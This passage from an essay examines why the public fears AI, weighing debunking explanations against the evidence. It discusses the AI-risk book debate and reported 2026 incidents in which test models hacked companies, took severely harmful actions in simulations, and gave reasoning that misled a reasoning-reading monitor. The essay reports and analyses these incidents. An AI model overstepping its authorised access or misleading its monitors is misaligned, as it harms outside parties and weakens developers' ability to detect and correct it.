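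This is very close to the test that Korman describes for beliefs. The model concluded that it was in a simulation almost regardless of the evidence, so its statement was worth very little. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. But researchers could debunk the statement by rerunning the same model with different evidence. Nobody can do that with the American public, which is one reason to be wary of confident explanations of people's fear of AI.

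An AI catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would require that a system do serious harm its developers didn't intend, that they be unable to stop it, and that the damage be irreparable. The incidents are strong evidence that the first can happen, but weaker evidence that developers would be unable to stop a system. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that the problem was this severe, and it found the incidents by searching old records, in one case about seven months after the event. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning misled the monitor too. But other monitors would have caught it, and nobody tried to stop a model and failed. The incidents provide no evidence about irreparable damage.

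There are other reasons not to read too much into these incidents. The models had been told to attack something, and they lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide what they had done or worked together. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so the problem may be getting smaller. Anthropic is cautious about that comparison because the newer models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

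Anthropic also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because the records covered all kinds of tests and training runs, and a model without internet access can't use the internet to break into anything.

When the first reports came out, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether this was a real worry or marketing. OpenAI had disclosed a break-in nine days earlier, and a Constellation analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of having three. A company may well enjoy looking formidable, and the incidents suit Anthropic's case for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But the evidence doesn't all come from Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by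 Mythos 5 in a separate test, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing. The Constellation article also makes a better objection than the joke, because it addresses the evidence. It says that the break-ins wouldn't have happened without prompting and that it is unclear whether models are escaping on their own.

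None of this can explain why most Americans were already wary of AI in 2023. Someone who decided then that AI was uncontrollable purely because he hated Elon Musk had no good reason to think so, and the events of 2026 don't change that. Once he reads about them, though, he has some evidence for a modest version of his belief. Kahane distinguishes between whether someone's belief is justified and whether it could be. A study of public opinion can help establish whether people's fears are justified, but a government deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether they could be.

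### Explaining without dismissing

Researchers can legitimately study attitudes to AI without assessing how dangerous it is. A psychologist who measures how moral conviction affects chatbot use is studying people, and doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction first. Mary Douglas defended her theory of risk in much the same way. Even explaining a fear in terms of power need not belittle it, since safety advocates count the concentration of power among the risks of AI.

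Explaining a fear amounts to dismissing it when someone uses the explanation to draw a conclusion it can't support about the danger or about what to do. If surveys show that people fear AI because they distrust AI companies, an executive can reasonably conclude that the companies should try to earn more trust, but not that her next model needs less testing. Someone who uses the distraction argument to justify ignoring a catastrophic risk without estimating it makes a similar mistake.

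Safety advocates make the opposite mistake when they treat popularity as evidence of danger. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of adults are concerned about a threat to human survival is very weak evidence that there is one, just as a debunking explanation of their views wouldn't show that there isn't. The finding is also a poor guide to what they want, because a voter who mainly fears fraud has not endorsed Yudkowsky's three steps. Polls can show that a policy has public support, which in a democracy is a reason to consider it, even if the public's reasons differ from the experts'.

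### Safety advocates explain their opponents too

Bengio writes that arguments for faster AI often come from extremely rich people and industry lobbyists with a financial interest in it. Mowshowitz thinks fear of losing credibility or respectability motivates many attacks on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he calls Andreessen's venture capital firm a bad-faith actor. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), he quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who says that most heads of the leading labs once shared the book's caution but gave in to personal rivalries and competitive pressure.

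These explanations may all be true. Kahane warns that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute, and here they do. An investor in AI would lose money if the public came to believe in the danger, and an employee of a safety organisation would lose her job if everyone stopped believing in it. Counting only the investor's motive favours one side without showing that it is right.

Bengio does at least follow Lewis's order by answering the lobbyists' argument before he mentions their money. He says that a medical breakthrough that doubled our lifespans wouldn't be worth a risk of everyone dying. Whether that is a good answer depends on how large the risk is, not on the lobbyists' money. Mowshowitz has also written at great length about the arguments themselves. But he says that the confident view that people would keep control of a superintelligence shouldn't need any rebuttal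 beyond "come on now, think about it for a minute". Bengio criticizes his opponents for the same thing, feeling certain without a chain of reasoning.

Some of the book's defenders wanted critics to show which side they were on. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Aella, who compares the authors to a man warning of an asteroid and wishes more reviewers would begin by saying they are very worried about it too. That is sensible if an asteroid is coming, but the reviewers were asked to judge whether one is. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, Clara Collier describes a temptation among safety advocates to embrace the book because anything that makes people think about AI risk must be good. Anyone who does so is judging an argument by its usefulness, which is no better than judging it by its origin. Safety advocates also don't agree about the thesis. Scott Alexander writes in his *Book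 Review* that most people in AI safety, including him, are "uncertain and confused".

Several critics have addressed the claim itself, as Piper asked. The economist Robin Hanson argues that an AI system's training gives some indication of its later goals, and that we may have a long time to observe AI systems and reward the ones that behave well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often scathing about the AI industry, doubts that a superintelligence would set out to eliminate people, or would be certain to win if it did. But he agrees that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should worry more. Mowshowitz thinks Marcus has misunderstood the argument, which requires only that a superintelligence be indifferent to people, but he praised Marcus's review for dealing with what mattered.

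Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the book's evidence. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labour, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think their work will destroy the world. A safety advocate who replied only that Mechanize stands to make money would be dismissing their argument by explaining why they make it, as Chiang did with the billionaires.
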